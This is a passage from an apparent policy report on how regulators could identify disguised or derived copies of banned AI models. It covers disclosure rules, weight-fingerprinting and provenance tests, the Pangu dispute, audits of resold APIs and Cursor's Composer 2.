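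Newsom argued that the Californian bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. That criticism applies to the bill's definition of covered models. It does not affect the idea of a derivative, which a regulator could apply to a model of any size.

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule uses purpose as well as size to define which AI systems it covers. Since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain kinds of AI. Developing a system includes substantively modifying one, so a company can be covered even if it started from someone else's model. But the rule generally excludes a company that customises or fine-tunes another developer's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use.

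Distinguishing internal use from sale is useful for a ban, because a firm that adapts a model for its own accounts department is less likely to spread it than one that sells the result. But the distinction depends on what the user intends to do, and an internal copy can leak or be sold later. An exception for internal use makes more sense in a rule about investment, where the worry is which companies American money helps to build, than in a rule about a model that is dangerous to use at all.

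### Making companies disclose what they use

All of these rules assume that someone knows where a model came from. The House committees' joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, dated 20 November 2026, suggests that this is often untrue. The committees found that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads from the leading public library over the previous year, but that their use inside American companies was hard to track, because a company can download a model's weights without dealing with its developer. The report used Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash as case studies. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them.

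A list of banned names might have to be long. DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. A family can contain many models of different sizes and dates, so the number of names is presumably larger. Airbnb's customised Qwen models power an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and few of those people probably know which model is replying.

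One of the report's five groups of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes two proposals that fit that aim closely: a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, modelled on the lists of components that some software suppliers already give their customers. For Composer 2, such a list would presumably have named Kimi K2.5 as the base model from the start. The House Committee on Homeland Security contrasts models with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress spent $5 billion removing from American networks. Officials could find that equipment, such as a radio on a tower, more easily than they can find a model.

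According to The Jerusalem Post, the Trump administration's Treasury and White House science office discussed a simpler measure, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice by embarrassing companies, without imposing restrictions that would anger the industry or Beijing. It was unclear in mid-November whether the idea had much support. A bill that moved forward in Congress in September has the related aim of promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

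A notice on a website would work for Airbnb, which knows that it uses Qwen, but would work less well further down the supply chain. Thousands of companies write software with Cursor, and before March 2026 one of them could have declared in good faith that it used no Chinese models. A bill of materials would handle this better, because each supplier passes its list to the next, but if one supplier lies or doesn't know what it uses, everyone after it gets a false record. A bill of materials would also need a rule on what counts as a component. The original weights clearly count, but it is less clear whether a developer should list a model whose answers it used in training.

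Disclosure rules do not themselves ban any model, so a company can still legally use one it has declared. They could still make an alias rule much easier to enforce. Without them, a regulator has to prove that a renamed product is a banned model without access to the company's records. If companies had to record where their models came from, the regulator could ask for those records, and a company that had none would be breaking the law even if nobody could establish which model it was using. Honest companies would also discover a problem before a ban affected them.

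DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Alias orders usually give one day's notice, which would be far too short for such a replacement.

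## Can a comparison of weights show that one model was made from another?

If a company's records of where its model came from are missing or falsified, a regulator can still compare the model's weights with those of the banned one. Researchers can usually tell from the weights whether two models share an origin, even after much further training, but they find it harder to tell which came first. For a hosted model, the regulator would need a legal power to demand the weights, or would have to work only from the model's answers.

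### Exact copies

The simplest test uses a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a good formula nobody knows how to make two different files that share one. Renaming a file does not change its hash. A regulator could publish the hash of every banned file, and a platform could automatically check each upload against the list, with practically no false positives.

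A hash can identify a renamed model only if the file is otherwise unchanged. Altering one weight out of seven billion by a tiny amount produces a completely different hash, which does not show that the two files are nearly the same. Routine steps such as saving the weights in another format or at lower precision also change the hash.

### Why related weights stay close

Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Training then adjusts them until the model works, but many different arrangements work equally well. For example, the neurons in a layer (small units that each respond to some pattern in the input) can swap positions without changing the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. The random start largely determines which arrangement a model ends up with, so two teams could train on the same data and get models that give similar answers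 but have unrelated weights in matching positions. Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model's weights and usually changes each of them only slightly.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b, multiply each weight in a by the weight in the same position in b, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

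The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a model has only four weights, (4, −3, 1, −2), and fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, −2.9, 1.2, −2). The products of the matching weights add up to 30.3 and the lengths multiply to about 30.33, so the similarity is 0.999. An independently trained model might have the weights (−1, −2, 3, 4). Its products with the original add up to −3 and the lengths multiply to 30, so the similarity is −0.1.

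With only four weights to compare, unrelated models could easily get a high score by chance. The typical chance score is about one divided by the square root of the number of weights, so with a million weights it is about 0.001. Using *modelDNA*, a free tool for tracing models, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report that a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The weights of one fine-tuned version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had changed so little that it scored 0.9998, and the tool misclassified it as a compressed copy.

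Adding random noise to a copied model's weights tends to ruin the model before it hides the resemblance to the original. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added noise to the part of a small Llama model that represents its vocabulary. When the noise was 30% as large as the weights, the similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.958, and the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54.1% to 51.3%. When the noise was as large as the weights, the similarity was still 0.707, but the exam score was 26%, about the same as guessing.

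In the same paper, Zhang and Goldstein tested whether shared training data could make unrelated models look related. They trained four small models, using two random starts and two sets of data. Only models with the same start had clearly similar weights, whether or not their data matched. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports the same pattern with a different fingerprint. An honest developer can therefore use the same public data as everyone else without coming under suspicion. But two models trained separately from the same random start would count as related, even though neither was made from the other.

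### A test with a p-value

A similarity score does not say how high is too high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, deal with this by calculating a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the two models had started from independent random weights. Their main test works like this:

1. Take the same layer from both models. Each row of weights in it belongs to one neuron.
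2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. Pair the neurons off, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Look at the order of the pairs. If one model descends from the other, neuron 1 should pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the order should be random.
5. Measure the order with Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of neurons and d is how far apart the two members of each pair are in the numbering.
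6. Convert r into a p-value, then combine the p-values from all the layers with a standard formula called Fisher's method.

If a layer has five neurons and only the third and fourth have swapped places, the squared distances add up to 2 and r is 0.9. That would be weak evidence, because five items often fall roughly into order by chance. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so an r of 0.9 would be practically impossible by chance.

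The test works because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Ordinary training methods don't treat neuron 7 differently from neuron 700, so the numbering in two independent models should match only by chance. The p-value is valid as long as one of the two models was trained with such a method. A regulator that knows the banned model was trained this way doesn't have to trust the company under investigation.

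Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. Every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10^−308, about the smallest number the software could handle, while the p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A valid test should produce this even spread, which means a cut-off of 0.01 would wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred. As a harder check, the researchers trained two models of identical design on the same data from different random starts, and the main test found no link between them at any of four stages of training.

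The results also show that names can be misleading. Llama 2 and the original Llama have the same developer and almost the same name, but the p-value for the pair was 0.60, so there was no sign that one came from the other. Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, turned out to be related to Llama 2 despite its different name. A ban on "Llama" by name would have covered both Llama models but not Miqu.

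### Comparing what happens inside

Other fingerprints compare how two models respond internally to the same text. *REEF* (2024) is a well-known example. The tester gives both models the same statements and records how strongly the neurons in a chosen layer respond to each one. For each model this makes a table, with a row for every statement and a column for every neuron. After subtracting the average from each column, the tester compares the tables X and Y with a formula called centered kernel alignment:

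CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula measures whether statements that get nearly the same response from one model, such as "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", also get nearly the same response from the other. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, and the models can have different numbers of them.

This flexibility makes *REEF* more likely to miss related models. Zhang and Goldstein compared methods on a public benchmark, with the cut-off set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged. They found that *REEF* detected 63.4% of the related pairs, while a method based on the cosine similarity of weights detected 94.3%. Their own method, which matches up the two models' vocabularies and calculates a p-value, detected them all. They had an interest in their method doing well, but the gap between *REEF*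 and the weight-based methods is plausible, because models trained on similar text may well learn to represent the same statements as similar even when the models are unrelated.

### What survives alteration

A fingerprint is most useful to a regulator if it survives the changes people routinely make to models. The table draws on the three main studies described above and on *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), which compares mathematical summaries of weight matrices.

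| Alteration | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy further training | Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) than Llama 2 | Zhu and colleagues' test still gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10^−308 |
| Pruning | Models with up to 70% of their weights removed | *Ghost in the Transformer* still identified the source |
| Pruning with retraining | Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta cut down from an 8-billion-weight model | Zhu and colleagues could tell which layers Meta had kept |
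| Merging | Monarch-7B, a blend of three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the shares as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 |
| Duplicating layers | SOLAR, which has 48 layers taken from Mistral 7B's 32 | Zhang and Goldstein identified the layers; Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match |
| Replacing the vocabulary | A small Qwen model, retrained with new vocabulary weights | Zhang and Goldstein found no link after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but a p-value of 10^−4750 after 3.3 billion |
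| Reordering neurons | Any model | Zhu and colleagues' main test fails; a second test still works |

Llemma is the most relevant case for a ban. Two developers in turn did the extra training, which came to 37.5% of what Meta had used for Llama 2. If one company had done all of it, that company would probably have passed the EU's one-third threshold, but a comparison of weights would still have shown that the model was made from Llama 2. Composer 2 is a harder case because, by Cursor's account, its further training was about eight times as large as Llemma's relative to the base model.

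The vocabulary result is surprising because more training made the link easier to find. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the weights their method normally compares and started new ones from zero. As the new weights learned to work with the rest of the model, which still came from Qwen, they took on Qwen's arrangement.

Reordering a model's neurons defeats the main test, which depends on how they are numbered. Zhu and colleagues' second test matches the two models' neurons twice, once with each of two sets of weights that must be reordered together, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results behaved like p-values across the 141 unrelated model pairs. It also found the link after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. Deliberate disguise can still weaken fingerprints, including some that researchers had thought robust.

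A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, which makes merges easier to analyse than they sound. The parents are often fine-tuned versions of one base model and almost identical to each other, so Bin Adil and Aamir take each parent's differences from the base and calculate which mixture of them best fits the merged model. They have to start with a list of possible parents, and when they left one model's true parent off the list, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 44%. These shares describe only the weights, so a merge with a 36% share from a banned model could have all of that model's dangerous abilities or none of them.

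No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student model learns from the teacher's answers and has none of its weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student and its teacher as independent. A student can still be related by weights to a different model, if its developer built it from an existing one. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) includes one such student, called Distill-Qwen, among the relatives of Qwen2.5. A weight test would link such a model to Qwen but not to its teacher.

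### Parents and siblings

Zhu and colleagues' test shows that two models are related, but not how. If a government banned Vicuna 1.5, a chatbot that researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 2, the test would link Vicuna to Llama 2, which came first, and to Code Llama, which was also made from Llama 2 but not from Vicuna. Both would look like disguised copies of a banned model. Similarly, the Official and Provisional IRA had a common origin, but that did not make them one organisation.

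Release dates help, since a model can't descend from one that didn't yet exist, but a company may have had a model privately for months before releasing it. The size of the differences also helps, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) combines two measures to separate models with a common base from those that merely belong to the same series. Identifying the exact parent is still difficult. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran *REEF* on 34 models, the true parent ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. Such a ranking would give an investigator a good lead, but a prosecutor would need to establish which candidate was the parent.

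A ban on a base model largely avoids the problem of telling a model's descendants from other models built on the same base, because every model related to a base that its developer trained from scratch should descend from it. If the banned model is a fine-tuned one, regulators would need evidence that the suspect model has the particular changes made by that fine-tuning. These changes are much smaller than the features shared by all models built on the same base.

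### The Pangu dispute

These methods were tested publicly in the summer of 2025. On 30 June, the Chinese company Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, in a paper posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple fingerprint. Each layer of the models it compares has four matrices that control which earlier words the model attends to. For each of the four, the paper plots the standard deviation of the weights (how spread out they are) from the first layer to the last, then measures how closely the curves for two models match. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve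 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

The accusers theorized that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, converting it into a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each word and then training it further. Alibaba had done this with a smaller Qwen model, and the curves had persisted there too. Besides the main correlation, the accusers had evidence from Huawei's published code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as the business news site TMTPost reported. A later update, reposted by sweetsky123 in *LLM-Fingerprint*, adds that Pangu has an extra set of attention weights that Qwen used up to version 2.5 and that most other open models have dropped.

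Huawei's research lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said that it had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported. Using open-source code could explain the copyright notice, but not the correlation. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub. Someone claiming to work on Pangu anonymously posted that the team had trained on other companies' models, and Huawei declined to comment on the post, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*.

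The correlation of 0.927 was weaker evidence of copying than it looked. Each curve has only one point per layer, and smooth curves can resemble each other by chance, which is presumably why unrelated models scored as high as 0.7. Twelve models make 66 pairs, too few to show how often two models would score above 0.9 when no weights had been copied. The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributes them to natural variation among models trained with similar methods. If similar methods can produce 0.9, a company that used Qwen's code and settings, but none of its weights, might have scored close to 0.927.

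Later work makes the accusation harder to dismiss. On the larger benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, the same fingerprint detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. That result supports the method in general but doesn't prove anything about Pangu, which Zhang and Goldstein list under "Models of unclear origin". In July 2025, a neuron-matching test with a p-value would have been much better evidence than a correlation with no agreed cut-off. Bin Adil and Aamir say that people argued for days over the correlation before anyone showed it alongside the scores of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Their own tool always prints those background scores and reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

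### One per cent of three million

Huawei was a single suspect, but a regulator looking for copies of a banned model might want to search a whole library of models. Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Suppose 3,000 of them descend from a banned model, and a test catches every one but also flags 1% of the rest.

| | Number of models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
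| Descended from the banned model | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Unrelated | 2,997,000 | 29,970 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 32,970 |

Even with a 99% accurate test, only about 9% of the flagged models would be descendants, so the regulator would accuse roughly ten innocent uploaders for every guilty one. The figures would be worse for a model with fewer descendants, and worse still if the regulator repeated the search for every name on a long list.

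The number of false alarms would be lower, because many models on the site are for images or sound, or have a shape that rules out any connection. If only 300,000 were plausible candidates, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but that trial is too small to rule out many false matches in a large library. Even if the comparisons were independent of each other, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. At that rate, a search of 3 million unrelated models would produce about 84,000 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their result means only "no errors at this scale".

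Tests that give p-values have a large advantage here, because the regulator can choose a far stricter cut-off than 1%. With a cut-off of one in ten billion, it should expect 0.0003 false alarms from the entire library. A stricter cut-off does not necessarily miss more descendants. On Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, any cut-off from 0.001 down to 10^−125,105 gave the same verdicts.

With a cut-off that strict, chance resemblance would cause few false accusations, and most would come from other mistakes. An official might download the wrong file, or compare a suspect model with a supposed banned model that was itself someone's fine-tuned copy. The p-value doesn't account for such mistakes. If they affected one comparison in 10,000, a search of 3 million models would still produce about 300 false accusations, each with a p-value that looked like overwhelming evidence.

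## Can a model be identified when only its answers can be seen?

An investigator of a rebranded API, such as a homework helper that forwards questions to somebody else's model, can't compare weights and can only send questions and read the answers. Researchers have developed several tests that are fairly good at showing when a service is not running the model its seller names. To enforce a ban, a regulator has to show that the service is running a particular undisclosed model, which is harder.

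### Asking the same questions many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer one question in several ways. A single match or mismatch therefore means little, and an investigator has to compare large collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out an early version of such a test. It requires a reference copy of the model, which is easy to get if the weights are public:

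1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and asked for a continuation of each.
2. Send every prompt many times to both the service and the reference copy, using the same settings.
3. Take the answers to a given prompt two at a time, and work out the share of positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance D = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two collections).
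5. Shuffle the answers randomly between the two collections, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 60% of positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a mixed pair, with one answer from each, matches at only 40%. Then D is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.4) = 0.4. If both collections came from the same model, mixed pairs would also match at about 60% and D would be close to 0.

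With ten answers per prompt from each side, the test typically detected compressed and watermarked versions of a model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. The test detected a swap for an entirely different model almost every time, but for some pairs of closely related Llama models, it missed the swap about a quarter of the time.

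In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang had co-founded one of the companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

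Compression or a wrong setting can change a model's answers, so the 11 failures do not show that companies had swapped in other models. A customer may fairly complain about any undisclosed change, but the test's sensitivity to such changes is a problem for a regulator, because a lightly compressed copy of a banned model would fail the test and should presumably still be banned.

The test is also awkward for a regulator because it starts from the assumption that the two sources are the same and checks for evidence that they differ. An investigator who asked only a few questions would probably find no difference even if the models differed, so a pass is weak evidence that a service is the banned model.

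A homework helper may also add hidden instructions to every question, such as to explain each step like a patient tutor. These would change the answers, so the service could fail the test even if its model was an exact copy. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a newer audit method, lists prompts and serving software among the things that can disrupt older methods.

### Audits of substituted and resold models

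Much of this research is about sellers who advertise an expensive model and supply a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested detection methods against sellers trying to evade them. A seller could send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the advertised one.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses fewer questions. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one answer per question from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Asking each question once presumably makes the audit harder to spot.

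Zhang and colleagues audited shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. In late 2025 they tested eight models through each of three services, for 24 combinations. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends carefully chosen questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this test, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

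Researchers tested the tools on six services they had set up themselves. Three were honest about which model they ran, and three substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged the honest services in 4.7% of trials and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

One result suggests that a fingerprint can correctly detect a substitution but misidentify the substitute. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that LLMmap matched to GLM-4-9B, a small and much weaker model. But on a competition mathematics test these services scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues consider this gap much smaller than such a swap should cause. LLMmap can only match a service to models in its database, and the real one may have been missing. A customer who wants a refund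 needs to know only that the service was not GPT-5. But if GLM-4-9B had been banned, a regulator relying on the match might have accused the seller of supplying a model it had never used.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning cut back to save money. If so, it was still the same model, and a ban on Gemini 2.5 Flash should cover it despite its poor performance.

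The newer method in *KBF* looks for differences near the limits of each model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions its developers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. With only 16 checks, however, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%, even if the checks were independent.

### Testing for descent instead of identity

A test of identity is meant to determine whether two services give answers from the same source. Regulators would need a test of descent for a product like Composer 2, which Cursor made by training Kimi K2.5 much further. Such a test is meant to determine whether one model was made from another, even if its answers have changed.

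Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model is descended from a supposed parent by sending models short random prompts whose next token is hard to predict. They count how often the suspect produces the same next token as the parent, and how often it matches each of a set of unrelated control models. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

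For example, suppose a suspect agrees with the banned model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 1,200. The rates are 0.50 and 0.40, with an average p of 0.45, and the standard test for two proportions gives

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(2p(1 − p) / 3,000) ≈ 7.8

A difference that large would almost never arise by chance. If the suspect had agreed with the banned model on only 1,230 prompts, z would be about 0.8, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

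Across two collections of public models, more than 600 in all, 90% to 95% of the links the method reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real links (its recall). Using more prompts improved recall but reduced precision, because the test began to detect faint similarities between unrelated models. The z-test rules out chance, but not other reasons two models might be alike, such as similar training data.

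Precision also depends on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other. Precision was close to 100% when the investigator already had a particular parent in mind, as a regulator enforcing a ban would. It would be lower in a search of a whole public library, where few models would be descendants.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model derives from another by comparing their wrong answers, much as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same odd mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 on which the original model confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model would rarely choose. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B repeated 39 of the original's 40 answers. Qwen3-1.7B, which is unrelated despite its name, repeated 10, the number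 expected from guessing among four options.

At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs and the method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in the models' prompt formats. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best of the older methods found 81.6%.

A 1% error rate is far too high for searching a large library, as the calculation for weight comparisons showed. Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested only 672 unrelated pairs, too few to show how the method would perform with a much stricter cut-off. They did not test it against a company that knew the questions and trained its model to answer them differently. They advise against using Stemma as the only basis for enforcement.

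Another approach produces exact p-values, but needs help from the original developer. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize text from late in their training better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled its training data and recorded the order, an investigator can test whether later examples are more predictable to the suspect model. Because the order was random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance.

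Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of 10^−8 or less for all but six. The method works best if the service reveals the probability its model assigns to each token, although an investigator can estimate these probabilities from the answers. Getting the training record is a bigger obstacle. A foreign government enforcing a ban on Kimi K2.5 would have to get it from Moonshot, which might not want to help.

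### Why distilled models cause false matches

A distilled model has learned to answer as its teacher does, so a test based on answers may link it to the teacher even though it has none of the teacher's weights. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, counting different settings separately, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode. It measured habits that a task does not require, such as looking up a flight reservation before cancelling it. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, made the same optional choices as Sonnet 82.6% of the time when it was set to reason first, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. But Opus was slightly closer to Sonnet on average across three measures of tool use (83.0% to 82.7%), and clearly closer in its wording.

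In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues distilled a model, and the way it used tools became more like the teacher's and less like another model's. Distillation can therefore cause this kind of resemblance, but the experiment does not prove that it did so for Kimi K2. The resemblance is also no evidence that Kimi K2 contains Claude's weights.

Models can also resemble each other without distillation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Their test avoids this problem, but in principle it could flag a distilled model. It checks only whether the suspect model is independent of the original's training, and a model trained on the original's answers is not independent.

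Student models rarely imitate their teachers perfectly. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distilled models became more like their teachers but could still differ in style, formatting and how they worded warnings. These differences help distinguish a student from an exact copy of its teacher, but are less useful for distinguishing it from a fine-tuned copy, which can differ from the original in the same ways.

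Developers can make a model easier to identify by planting a fingerprint before they release it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint that passes to students, which are models trained on another model's outputs. It was detectable in a student even when only 5% of the training examples came from the subject in which the developer had planted it. Five other planted fingerprints did not pass to students in the same experiment. For a ban, it might be useful to plant one fingerprint that passes to students and one that does not. A model with both would probably be a copy, while a model with only the first could be a student, or a copy from which someone had removed the second.

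*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to mark a model's answers so that its developer can later detect other models trained on them. None of these methods helps with a model already in circulation without a mark.

Access to the model's internals gives a clearer answer. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over a text. It still matched distilled models to the base models whose weights they contained, with similarity scores of at least 0.987. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats copying and distillation as separate problems with separate tests. A regulator should probably do the same, because a single "relatedness" score mixes the two. Stemma's benchmark, for instance, counts some distilled models as relatives.

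### How Composer 2's origin came to light

A developer exposed Cursor's Composer 2 by finding Kimi's name in a model ID, not through a statistical test. According to VentureBeat, the developer found it by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. Cursor's launch announcement had called Composer 2 "frontier-level coding intelligence" without mentioning Kimi.

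A company can put any model ID it likes on a request. The ID was good evidence here because Cursor had no obvious reason to invent it, and eWeek reported that the company confirmed the link after users pressed it for an explanation.

*Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, on besthub.dev, reports that Moonshot staff also tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. The article is a weak source and wrongly calls Cursor's head of developer education a co-founder. Even if the report is right, a shared tokenizer would not prove that Composer 2 was built from Kimi, because a company can use another developer's public tokenizer and train its own weights from scratch.

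The tests described above may or may not have found the link between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5. A test of identity would almost certainly have shown that the two models gave different answers, which nobody disputed. A test of descent would have been more relevant, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy further training can remove the similarities their method needs. They tested models with up to 4 billion weights, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested models with up to 14 billion. Kimi K2.5 is far larger, and Cursor says the further training used about three times as much computing power as training the base model.

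The fullest information came from Cursor itself. It later published a paper with its training recipe, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarises. Its owner, Anysphere, also briefed the House committees investigating Chinese models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

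### What a regulator could demand

Anyone with an account can run most of these tests. A regulator with legal powers could also order a company to hand over its weights and records, which would help answer different questions.

| Evidence | Who can get it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Anyone with an account | That a service is not the model it claims to be, or probably belongs to a certain family | Distillation and similar training can cause false matches |
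| Model IDs in network traffic | Anyone with the technical skill, if the service exposes them | What the company calls the model | The company can change the label |
| Weights | A regulator with an order, if the company has them | Descent, often even after heavy training | The company may hand over a different model's weights |
| Contracts, invoices and server logs | A regulator with an order | Who supplied the model, and when | The records may be missing or false |

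If a company simply resells access to a model, its invoices may be more useful to a regulator than any fingerprint. The homework helper only forwards questions, so it has no weights to hand over, but it presumably receives a monthly bill from the company that answers them. The regulator could use that bill to identify the supplier and send it an order. In Cursor's case, Fireworks AI, which hosted the model, would have been an obvious company to ask.

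Tests based on answers would still be useful after a company had handed over its weights, because the regulator would need to check that they were the weights behind the public service and not those of a harmless model. The method of Gao and colleagues is much better suited to this check than to finding a disguised model, because the regulator could copy the service's settings and hidden instructions as well as its weights. If the answers differed, the company would have to explain why.

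The regulator could run a stricter check if the company also disclosed its random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. With the same weights, settings and seed, the regulator could regenerate a particular answer and should get almost the same words. *DiFR* distinguishes this kind of check from tests that compare whole collections of answers.

A company could pass such a check and switch models the next day. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and the same advice would suit a regulator. Ideally the regulator would use ordinary customer accounts, so that the company could not tell which questions were tests.

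Legal powers are of little use when nobody knows who runs a service. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who had not disclosed a verifiable identity, and four had closed before the study ended. For services like these, the answers may be the only evidence a regulator can get.

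## Does a model made from a banned one carry the same danger?

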